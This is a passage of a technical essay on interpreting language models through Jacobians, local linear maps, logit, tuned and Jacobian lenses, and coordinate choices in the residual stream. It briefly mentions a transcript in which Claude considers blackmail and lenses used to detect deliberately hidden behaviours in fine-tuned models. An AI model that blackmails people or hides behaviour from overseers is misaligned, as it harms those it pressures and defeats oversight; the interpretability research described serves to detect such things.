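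Golden tested the method on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters (Qwen 3 14B). The relative error was below 10⁻¹³ with double-precision numbers. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ at two lower precisions, and also tested a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The error depends on the precision because it comes only from rounding. The later version calls the models "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate than "locally" linear because the matrices are wrong even a short distance from the input.

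Golden then decomposes the matrices and translates their singular vectors into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The right singular vectors, which are directions in the input space, decode to words like "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated ones. The left singular vectors, which are directions in the output space, decode to continuations such as "most" and "first". The same analysis works on the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, recognisable words appear by layer 25, and the last layers add terms such as "span", "deck" and "coast".

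The matrices also have very low stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so one pair of singular vectors typically accounts for nearly all of the matrix. Qwen's weaker singular vectors often decoded to related words in other languages. After "The broken", for example, these words included the Chinese for "vase" and "window".

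### What one matrix per input explains

For any nonzero vector x and any vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² sends x to y, because xᵀx = |x|². If x is (1,2) and y is (3,4), the matrix has rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.6). Such a matrix exists even if y is chosen at random, so finding one that is exact for a single input does not by itself explain how a network computes its output.

This objection also applies to Golden's findings about the singular vectors. The matrix yxᵀ/|x|² has rank one, so its stable rank is exactly 1. Its input singular vector points along x and its output singular vector points along y. If x is a token's embedding and y is the model's final vector, then x decodes to the input token and y decodes to the model's most likely predictions. For a longer prompt, one can divide y among the tokens in arbitrary shares and build such a matrix for each token. These matrices would reproduce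 the output exactly, and their singular vectors would decode to prompt words and plausible continuations, even though they contain no information about how the model got from the prompt to its predictions. Only findings that go beyond this baseline, such as the words in the weaker singular vectors, can be evidence about the computation.

Golden's steering experiment, a pilot with three examples, has the same problem. Golden computed a detached Jacobian from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations. But Llama prompts all begin with the same marker, so even a rank-one matrix for that marker would write the old phrase's vector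 into every new prompt.

Golden builds the detached Jacobian from the model's own weights and the values recorded during the run, so unlike an arbitrary matrix, it can be split into contributions from tokens, layers, attention heads and MLPs that add up to the output. There is some evidence that such contributions are meaningful. Ali and colleagues added and removed the inputs that their frozen models rated as important, and tracked how the real models' predictions changed. Their ratings did better than those of existing methods on most tasks, which we would not expect of ratings from an arbitrary rank-one matrix.

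The contributions still depend on which parts one freezes. For example, the product ab equals 6 when a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing a gives the map 2b, which attributes the whole result to b, while freezing b gives 3a, which attributes it all to a. SwiGLU is also a product of two quantities that depend on the input. Golden freezes Swish(Wx), but one could instead freeze Zx and the sigmoid factor and let Wx vary. The resulting matrix would be equally exact but generally give different contributions.

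Freezing also leaves out much of what an explanation should cover. Ali and colleagues point out that the query side of attention drops out of the calculation and so receives no attribution. The frozen map can show what the last position received from "bridge", but not why an attention head attended to that token.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, conclude that the exact matrices of ordinary ReLU networks generally make little intuitive sense to people, so they change the network. Each neuron outputs the length of its input times a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. Its output can be large only if the input and weights point in nearly the same direction, so training pushes the weights to resemble useful patterns in the input. The matrix for a picture then shows recognisable parts of it, and accuracy stays close to that of standard image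 classifiers. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) makes the same contrast with ReLU networks, whose matrices lack this built-in meaning.

Having a matrix for each input explains the network only if a short rule determines the matrix from the input. For XOR, the rule is to check whether the inputs sum to more than 1. For denoisers, it is roughly that the basis follows the contours of the picture. For a language model, the rule would have to predict the attention weights and the other frozen values, which Golden's method copies from the run. Golden proposes computing the matrices for many prompts and looking for patterns, which might lead to such a rule but has not yet produced one.

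### Local maps fitted to many inputs

A map that holds for many similar inputs would be harder to dismiss. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) looks for such maps between successive layers and asks how much of each step merely reparameterises the vectors and how much changes what the model does. Yoo collected about 17,000 pairs of activation vectors per layer from Wikipedia text, each pair being one token's vectors before and after the layer. For a given vector, Yoo took its 64 nearest neighbours and fitted a linear map, of rank at most 64, to predict their next-layer vectors. The map is tokenwise, meaning it uses one position at a time. The remainder is whatever the map fails to predict.

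Yoo then replaced the layer's real output with the map's prediction, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. He compared this change with the map's relative error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and near 0 if they are unrelated. Two of the seven models belong to the Mamba family, which has no attention.

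| Model | Mean correlation between error and output change |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |

The fitted maps' outputs also pointed in almost the same direction as the real updates, while the remainders often pointed more than 60 degrees away. Yoo concludes that most of a layer's update behaves like a reparameterisation and that the functionally important computation is concentrated in the remainder.

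The fits do not establish this. A map of rank 64 in a space of 512 or more dimensions discards most directions, so it is not reversible and can't be a change of coordinates. A tokenwise step is not necessarily a redescription either, since a transformer's MLP works on one position at a time and does much of the model's computing. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a bad copy of a vector will usually disturb the output more than a good copy, whatever the error consists of. Large angles are also unsurprising, since two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

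The rank-one objection also applies to fits on many vectors. For any 64 linearly independent vectors and any 64 targets, some matrix of rank at most 64 maps each vector to its target. A small error is therefore informative only for vectors that Yoo did not use in the fit. Yoo cautions that the remainder depends on the type of map one fits and may mix several causes, including attention and nonlinear effects within a single position.

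His comparison of linear maps with small MLPs is more informative. Where the linear maps fitted well, with a relative error of 0.18, the correlation between error and output change was 0.80. Where they fitted badly, with an error of 0.62, it was 0.06. Small MLPs had nearly as large an error on the difficult cases, 0.57, but their correlation was 0.53 and they changed the output about a third as much. Two replacements can be almost equally far from the true vector and still affect the output very differently, so this distance is a poor measure of whether a local map has kept what the later layers use.

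## One fixed map per layer: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens uses one fixed matrix per layer to map an activation vector from layer ℓ to the final layer, where the model's own normalisation and unembedding turn it into token scores. If this works, a person can read a layer halfway through the network as a ranked list of tokens. Because the same matrix has to work for every input, it is much less likely to succeed by accident than a matrix built for a single input.

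The matrix is hard to choose because the same direction can have different meanings at different layers. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout, but a direction that represents "spider" at one layer may represent something else, or nothing, at another.

### Three maps to the final layer

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all have the form

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Mh + b)),

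where h is the vector at layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The matrix M and the vector b depend on the layer but not on the input.

| Lens | M | b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | the identity | zero |
| Tuned lens (2023) | trained to match the model's final output | trained with M |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | the average of the true Jacobian | zero |

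The logit lens, proposed by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, is named after the logits, the scores a model computes just before softmax. It skips the layers after the one being read, which is a natural thing to try because layers only add to the stream. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this assumes a middle layer already stores each concept along the direction it will have at the output. But only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding, and earlier layers can rotate, amplify and mix what they receive. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, which they introduced in 2023, uses an affine map for each layer, trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

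The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. Its matrix is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where t is the position of the vector, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is the average over all such pairs in a thousand texts. Later positions count because attention carries information forward, so a small change at one token can alter the final vectors of many others. The lens therefore ranks words by how strongly the vector disposes the model to say them, now or further on, averaged over many contexts.

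Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector of one token. Before normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with h. For the logit lens, the corresponding vectors are the rows of W_U, which are the same at every layer.

### Why a trained map skips ahead

One prompt in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then find how many legs a spider has. A good lens should show "spider" at a layer where the model has worked out the animal but not yet the number. The tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early.

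To see why, suppose that a later neuron writes "eight" into the stream by computing ReLU(2s + 2q − 3). Here s is 1 if the vector holds "spider", q is 1 if an attention head has brought in a question about legs from elsewhere in the text, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 if both s and q are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that 1 per cent of positions hold "spider", and that q is 1 at half of those.

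The neuron's output averages 0.5 at positions with "spider" and 0 at the others, so a least-squares fit of the output on s has a slope of 0.5, and the fitted map turns "spider" partly into "eight". The derivative of the output with respect to s is 2 where the neuron is on and 0 elsewhere. The neuron is on at only 0.5 per cent of positions, so the derivative averages 0.01, and the averaged Jacobian hardly turns "spider" into "eight". It does pass on "spider" itself, because the stream carries its contents forward by addition.

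The two methods would agree if activation vectors followed a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions) and nothing else that affects the output were correlated with them. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative would then equal the least-squares slope. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use the lemma to analyse the J-lens as an approximate least-squares map from a vector to the model's expected future output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activation vectors are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In the example, s isn't Gaussian either, since it is almost always 0 and occasionally 1.

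The tuned lens can also predict well while making little use of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's matrix is practically the identity in the first third of the layers of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes from b, which is the same for every input.

### Swapping two concepts

Lens vectors can also be used to edit an activation vector. To replace "spider" with "ant", one takes their lens vectors v_s and v_t, finds the coordinates of h along them, exchanges the two coordinates, and leaves the rest of h alone. If V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which gives the best-fitting coordinates when V is not square), then

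c = V⁺h and h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two entries of c.

For example, let v_s = (1,0,0), v_t = (1,1,0) and h = (3,1,5). The part of h in the plane of the two lens vectors is (3,1,0), which equals 2v_s + 1v_t, so the coordinates are (2,1). Exchanging them gives (1,2), which corresponds to v_s + 2v_t = (3,2,0). The remaining part, (0,0,5), is unchanged, so the patched vector is (3,2,5). Plain dot products would have given 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 1, because the two lens vectors overlap and dot products count the overlap twice.

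Finding the coordinates (2,1) only redescribes part of h, but swapping them is an intervention that changes h. Later layers should then produce the output they would for an ant. When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token of the prompt about webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from "8" to "6".

Lens vectors do not form a basis of the stream, because there are more tokens than dimensions and most vectors can be written as many different combinations of lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space is their name for the set of all such combinations. Any activation vector is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than about 10 per cent of the activations' variance, so these coordinates leave out most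 of what the stream holds.

### Results on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the chosen item's lens vector for another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials. This result alone would be weak evidence, because the method is designed to find directions that make the model say a word.

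They therefore built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation vector just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The part of this vector inside the J-space held only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, but when scaled to the same length as the other edits, it still put the new item in the top five in 59 per cent of trials. The rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent. This small effect vanished when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, so the rest of the vector had apparently worked by changing those coordinates in later layers.

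The spider example goes further, because the model never outputs "spider". On 50 prompts with such a hidden intermediate step, the swap made the corresponding new answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap could be changing the answer directly if the lens vector for "spider" already contains some "eight". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the vectors of the answers instead. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 layers earlier than the answer swap, on a scale that numbers layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's real depth. If both had worked by way of the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

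They also repeated the experiment using vectors obtained without the lens to represent the intermediates. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they held the lens coordinates fixed, the rate for the remainder fell to 6 per cent.

A calculation comes closest to the proposed description of layers in readable coordinates. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the last token, 21 reaches the top of the J-lens ranking at around layer 71, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. This matches the order of the calculation, but the lens shows only the values, not how the layers double 21 or add 7.

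If the network itself uses these coordinates, a swap should also work whatever the model does with the concept next. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along directions that do not match the number tokens.

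Some computations don't use the lens coordinates. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates of a model reading a Spanish passage, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only some of the model's circuits depended on the "Spanish" coordinate, though it had appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. The running character count that a model uses to decide when to break a line doesn't depend on the lens coordinates either.

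In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the two-step questions but hardly fell on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness ascribes to the brain. The narrower conclusion is that lens coordinates matter a lot for flexible, multi-step reasoning and for reporting on it, and much less for routine work on text.

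### How the lenses compare at different depths

An appendix to the same paper compares the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates. The J-lens found them most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations but large on the other four sets, which included translation and rhyme. On one prompt that leads the model from Mars to the colour red, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but gives fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward.

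Removing the J-lens vector for an intermediate also changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from another lens, and swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded more often. All three lenses have one vector per token, so testing single-word intermediates gives none of them an unfair advantage. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The choice of lens therefore depends on whether one wants to predict the model's output or identify the intermediates it uses along the way.

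The comparison also gives a rough measure of how far the stream's coordinates shift with depth. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine between its J-lens and logit-lens vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average is near 0 in the early layers, rises to about 0.7 over roughly twenty middle layers, and approaches 1 at the end. The logit lens's assumption is therefore badly wrong in the early layers and nearly right in the last ones.

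*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar pattern in Minerva-7B, a much smaller model. At 16 per cent of the model's depth, the J-lens already showed rival painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64 per cent onward, the two were almost indistinguishable. The practical difference was small. Between 61 and 94 per cent of the depth, the J-lens detected a suppressed word on 25 prompts, and the logit lens detected one on 21.

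In Claude, no lens gives readable words in roughly the first third of the layers, possibly because these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words. An experiment that used no lens supports this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 mixtures of two country names' embeddings and measured how close the resulting activation vector was to each country's vector. In early layers the vector shifted gradually with the mixture, but from around layer 38, where readable words also begin, it jumped to one country or the other.

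The J-lens may also be at fault. In early layers its vectors lie almost entirely in a small part of the stream's space, so J_ℓ discards most directions and is not even approximately a change of coordinates. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, an online post, reports that a modified version produces far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers. The two explanations can both be partly true, but given this result, we can't safely conclude that early layers contain no readable concepts just because the J-lens finds none.

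### What survives averaging

Ostrow and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the averaged Jacobian. Each Jacobian is valid only near its own point, so they see no reason to expect the average of many to behave like any of them. Suppose that in half of all contexts the layers keep the first coordinate and erase the second, and in the other half they do the reverse. The average matrix halves both coordinates, which the layers don't do in any context. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open language models and showed that the average differs visibly from the individual matrices.

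Averaging Jacobians can hide the effect of the inputs, as the XOR network shows. Its slope is (1,1) on half of the unit square and (−1,−1) on the other half, so if the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the average is (0,0). Neither input would appear to matter from this average, although together they determine the output.

Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, they write the size of the average response as a product,

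|Jv| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and lower if it changes direction. The context coherence ρ_c is 1 if the effect is the same in every text. The lens favours directions for which the product is large. For example, a document's topic has a steady effect over many tokens, while a word's part of speech has only a brief one. The slopes of the XOR network have a context coherence of 0.

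In tests on the four language models, the directions the lens favoured were more coherent than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences generated by three hidden states, and set how persistent or coherent each state was. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in nearly every run. They also prove that a direction which survives averaging may hold almost none of the variance or almost all of it, which makes the 10 per cent figure less surprising. A small share is therefore not evidence that the lens has missed the important directions, or that the model has a special compartment for them.

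*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's lens vector is the best direction for steering across contexts, even if the average Jacobian resembles no single Jacobian. If one adds the same tiny push to the activation vector in every context, a push along the lens vector raises the token's average score more than any other push of that length, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. This is consistent with the XOR case, where no fixed push raises the output on average. The average cannot show a concept that the network uses in opposite ways in different contexts.

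*How to track your tangent space* (2026) raises the separate problem that real activation vectors may lie on or near a thin surface inside the stream's space, and the network's behaviour on real text does not determine its Jacobian in directions that leave the surface. For example, if all data lie on the line y = 0, the functions x and x + 7y agree on every data point, but their Jacobians are (1,0) and (1,7), and the second points mostly off the line. Part of a lens vector may be arbitrary in the same way. The paper's remedy is to average only the part of each Jacobian that runs along the surface. The swaps on Claude suggest that the arbitrary part does not ruin the lens in practice. But a swap can push a vector off the surface, so its success does not prove that the model uses the whole lens vector on ordinary text.

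A possible compromise is to average only over similar cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts each layer's activation vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices with weights fitted on questions whose intermediate steps are known. They tested it on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, by translating the difference between a model's weights before and after training into words. The ordinary J-lens often ranked the same unrelated tokens near the top in many layers. The J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, it still uses one matrix per layer, so effects can cancel across clusters.

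### Concepts without a token

Even with a perfect average, the lens could only show concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. On a transcript in which Claude considers blackmail, the J-lens shows only "black", because "blackmail" is more than one token. Barez and colleagues also count this among the method's main limits. The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which is the animal and which is the answer.

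Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the vocabulary limit with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word, averaged the activation vectors at that point, and adjusted the result for the overall mean and spread. This lens does show "blackmail". Swapping its vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This supports the explanation above, because the template lens is also based on what tends to accompany a word, not on what changing the vector would cause.

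The J-lens also works on some models other than Claude. Outside researchers with an advance draft reproduced several of the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the average. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models. In its demonstration on a Qwen model, the lens shows "spiders" for the question about webs. Neuronpedia also warns that swaps easily overshoot on smaller models unless one edits fewer layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on that much older and smaller model. How the lens's quality depends on model size is still an open question.

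### Carrying a vector between layers

A lens maps each layer to the last one. Because every layer has lens vectors for the same tokens, the tokens can also serve as common labels for carrying a vector from any layer to any other. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *J-CoT* by writing the vector as a sparse, nonnegative combination of its own layer's lens vectors, then using the same coefficients with the other layer's lens vectors.

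In the example above, h = (3,1,5) had coordinates (2,1) for "spider" and "ant". If the lens vectors for these words at an earlier layer are (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), the transported vector is 2(0,1,0) + 1(0,1,1) = (0,3,1). Each word keeps its strength, but its direction changes. The remainder (0,0,5), which the two words could not express, is lost, so the transport is a change of coordinates only for the part of a vector that the lens can describe.

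Wu and colleagues prove that the route does not matter if each layer along the way exactly recovers the coefficients it was given. Otherwise, the recovery errors add up.

They use the transport to let a model reason for longer without writing its reasoning out as text. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, they extract the coefficients at layer 28, rebuild the vector at layer 12, add it to the activations there, and rerun the layers in between, up to eight times. The full system averaged 53.9 per cent on four sets of problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The average was 51.5 per cent with a trained adapter in place of the token-coordinate transport, and 49.5 per cent when the model had no access to the carried state.

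A fixed translation by tokens did better than a trained one, which is some evidence that the labels mean similar things at layers 12 and 28. The evidence is indirect, because the transported vector is only added to the activations already at layer 12, and the researchers trained the model's interface to use it. An ordinary run of the model never sends anything from layer 28 back to layer 12, so the experiment shows that the layers can share these coordinates, but not that they normally use them to pass information.

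## Whether the network itself singles out any coordinates

A lens takes its labels from the model's vocabulary. Different labels would give the same vectors different coordinates, and the layers might then look simpler or more complicated. So simplicity in one set of coordinates is evidence about the network only if there is a reason to prefer that set other than the researcher's choice.

### What survives every relabelling

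*Coordinate Free Interpretability Theory*, the LessWrong essay with the rule for rewriting layers, starts by requiring that a method for interpreting networks give the same answer in any reversible coordinates at each layer, including curved ones such as polar coordinates. The essay then works out what such a method could still find.

The rank of a layer's Jacobian could reveal a bottleneck. Suppose a layer turns 512 numbers into 512 others, but the output depends only on a 22-number summary of the input. The Jacobian then has rank at most 22 everywhere, and an invertible change of input or output coordinates does not alter its rank.

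Near a single point, smooth relabellings before and after a layer preserve only its rank. They replace the Jacobian J with PJQ, where P and Q can be any invertible matrices. With the right P and Q, any matrix of rank r becomes one with r ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (2,1) and (1,2) triples the average of two numbers and leaves their difference unchanged. If P is its inverse and Q is the identity, the result is the identity, so the factors 3 and 1 are lost, along with all lengths and angles.

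Even rank is less useful in practice than the essay suggests. The essay recommends looking for Jacobians of approximately low rank, but whether a Jacobian qualifies depends on the units. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.001 is approximately rank one, but measuring the second output in units a thousand times smaller makes both values 1.

Over larger regions, changes of coordinates also preserve the pattern of merging. In the essay's example on the values 1 to 5, renaming could not turn a function whose level sets (the groups of inputs that share an output) have sizes 3 and 2 into one with sizes 4 and 1. Renaming preserves only these sizes, because if two functions have level sets of the same sizes, one can make the functions identical by pairing up the groups and then the outputs.

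With continuous inputs, size stops mattering, because a smooth reversible map can stretch a short interval over the whole number line. Only topology still matters, such as whether the inputs that share an output form a line, a circle or a knot. For example, the XOR network outputs 0.5 along two parallel lines, x + y = 0.5 and x + y = 1.5, whereas a weighted sum takes each value along only one line, so no relabelling of the plane can turn the XOR network into a weighted sum.

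The same freedom means that we can't conclude anything from sparsity if all relabellings are allowed. Near a point, any layer can be put in the diagonal form above, in which each output depends on at most one input. The essay's author guesses that low-dimensional summaries would cover slightly less than half of interpretability and topology a small part of the rest, and concludes that we have to restrict the allowed relabellings.

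### Ways to narrow the choice

Activation functions that act on each entry separately restrict the choice of coordinates. If we rotate (1,−1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. If we apply ReLU first and then rotate, we get (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first moves the lines along which ReLU folds the plane, and no later matrix can move them back. We can reorder the neurons of a ReLU layer, or multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, without changing the network's behaviour, but this isn't true of an arbitrary rotation. If we only allow linear changes of coordinates, the hidden layer of an MLP therefore has a privileged basis, whether or not we can interpret its neurons. A curved change of coordinates can absorb an invertible activation function such as leaky ReLU, and then the neurons' axes are no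 longer special.

The data could also supply coordinates. Pixels have neighbours and words have an order, and an arbitrary relabelling of the input would destroy both. Some of this structure remains in later layers, because a convolutional layer mixes pixels only within a small window and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. But within each vector, the first matrix can mix the entries in any way. The essay's author also worries that coordinates taken from the data would build in what people know about the data, when the aim is to find out what the network has learned.

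The author's preferred candidate for singling out coordinates is robustness to small changes in the parameters. For example, a layer with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) does almost the same thing as one with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1). But the first is diagonal in the basis of average and difference, and the second is diagonal in the standard basis, 45 degrees away. So an interpretation that depends on either basis is fragile. By contrast, adding 0.001 to the first entry of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) rotates the basis in which it is diagonal by only about a hundredth of a degree.

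The essay does not test this idea, which also needs a second criterion because any fixed rotation is independent of the parameters and so passes automatically. Sparsity becomes useful again here, as long as the coordinates are linear. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), for example, looks for a basis in which the features of different layers interact more sparsely, on the view that the standard basis contains superfluous structure.

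Training is the last candidate for singling out coordinates. The residual stream is a good place to test whether it does, because the architecture gives the stream's axes no special role.

### Rotating the residual stream

One can rotate the stream without changing the model's behaviour by multiplying the output of everything that writes to it by a rotation R and building the inverse, Rᵀ, into every matrix that reads from it. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same R has to appear in the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding, and that this works because the normalisation commutes with rotations. RMSNorm, a common normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotations preserve length.

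Suppose a rotation takes h = (3, 4) to (5, 0). A component with weights (1, 0) computes 3 from h. Applying the same rotation to the weights gives (0.6, −0.8), and the component still computes 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 0 = 3. The rotated vector has one large entry and one zero entry, but the network's output is unchanged.

Physicists call this kind of redundancy in a description a gauge freedom. Van Nierop (2024) shows in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that a continuous family of weight settings gives the same transformer function, and that the usual way of writing a transformer removes only part of this redundancy.

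The coordinates of an attention head's queries and keys can similarly be changed without affecting its scores, which depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For example, the scores stay the same if we double every key and halve every query, or mix the entries of the keys with any invertible matrix and compensate in the queries. Many models use rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its queries and keys within a set of two-dimensional planes. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) finds that this reduces the allowed changes to rotating and rescaling within each plane. The architecture therefore singles out the planes, but no axes inside them. To avoid depending on a choice of axes, the paper studies products such as W_QᵀW_K, which stay the same under every allowed change.

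Some other quantities do depend on the choice of coordinates. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rewrites the language model Qwen3.5-9B so that the values in its stream are twice as large from layer 20 onward, with compensating changes to the weights and the residual connection. No output score moves by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error, but the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian from layer 19 to the last layer doubles. Comparing the sizes of such entries across layers is therefore unreliable. The rescaling does not change the words that a J-lens shows, because the lens normalises the vector before scoring it. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so they leave the cosines and swaps of the previous section unchanged.

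### Outlier axes in trained models

If the axes are arbitrary, a strong feature should be spread over all of them. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, each axis would typically carry about 1/√1280, or one thirty-sixth, of the feature's size. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few fixed entries of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Anthropic researchers looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted any entry with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier, and found that a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 dimensions.

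Another measure, kurtosis, needs no threshold. The kurtosis of a list of numbers is the average fourth power of their distances from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. It is about 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve, and about 1,280 if one of 1,280 entries dwarfs the rest. If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation vector should follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors. A high value shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 does not prove that they aren't, because features that themselves follow a bell curve would also give 3.

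The network does not need these axes. When the researchers rotated a whole trained model, its loss of about 3.02 barely changed. They then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and these models performed as well as the original. With one rotation shared by all layers, the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers compute in, but not in the stream's coordinates. With a different rotation for every read and write, the outliers almost disappeared, so they seem to build up when many layers use the same axes.

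These results are strong evidence against rounding errors as the cause. Normalisation isn't the cause either, because a model whose normalisation has no preferred axes still had outliers. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step points roughly along (1, 1), while ordinary gradient descent follows (3, 4). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. The rotation therefore changes the direction of Adam's step but leaves the gradient descent step the same.

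Anthropic did not test this directly, but *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each parameter separately, and about 3 with gradient descent. Gradient descent also produced the worst model, so this comparison alone doesn't show that a model can perform well without outliers. But Kaul and colleagues also built a version of Adam that collects its statistics in rotated coordinates, and this removed the outliers without hurting performance. They suspect that the outliers represent nothing in the text, because the same entries are outliers for every input.

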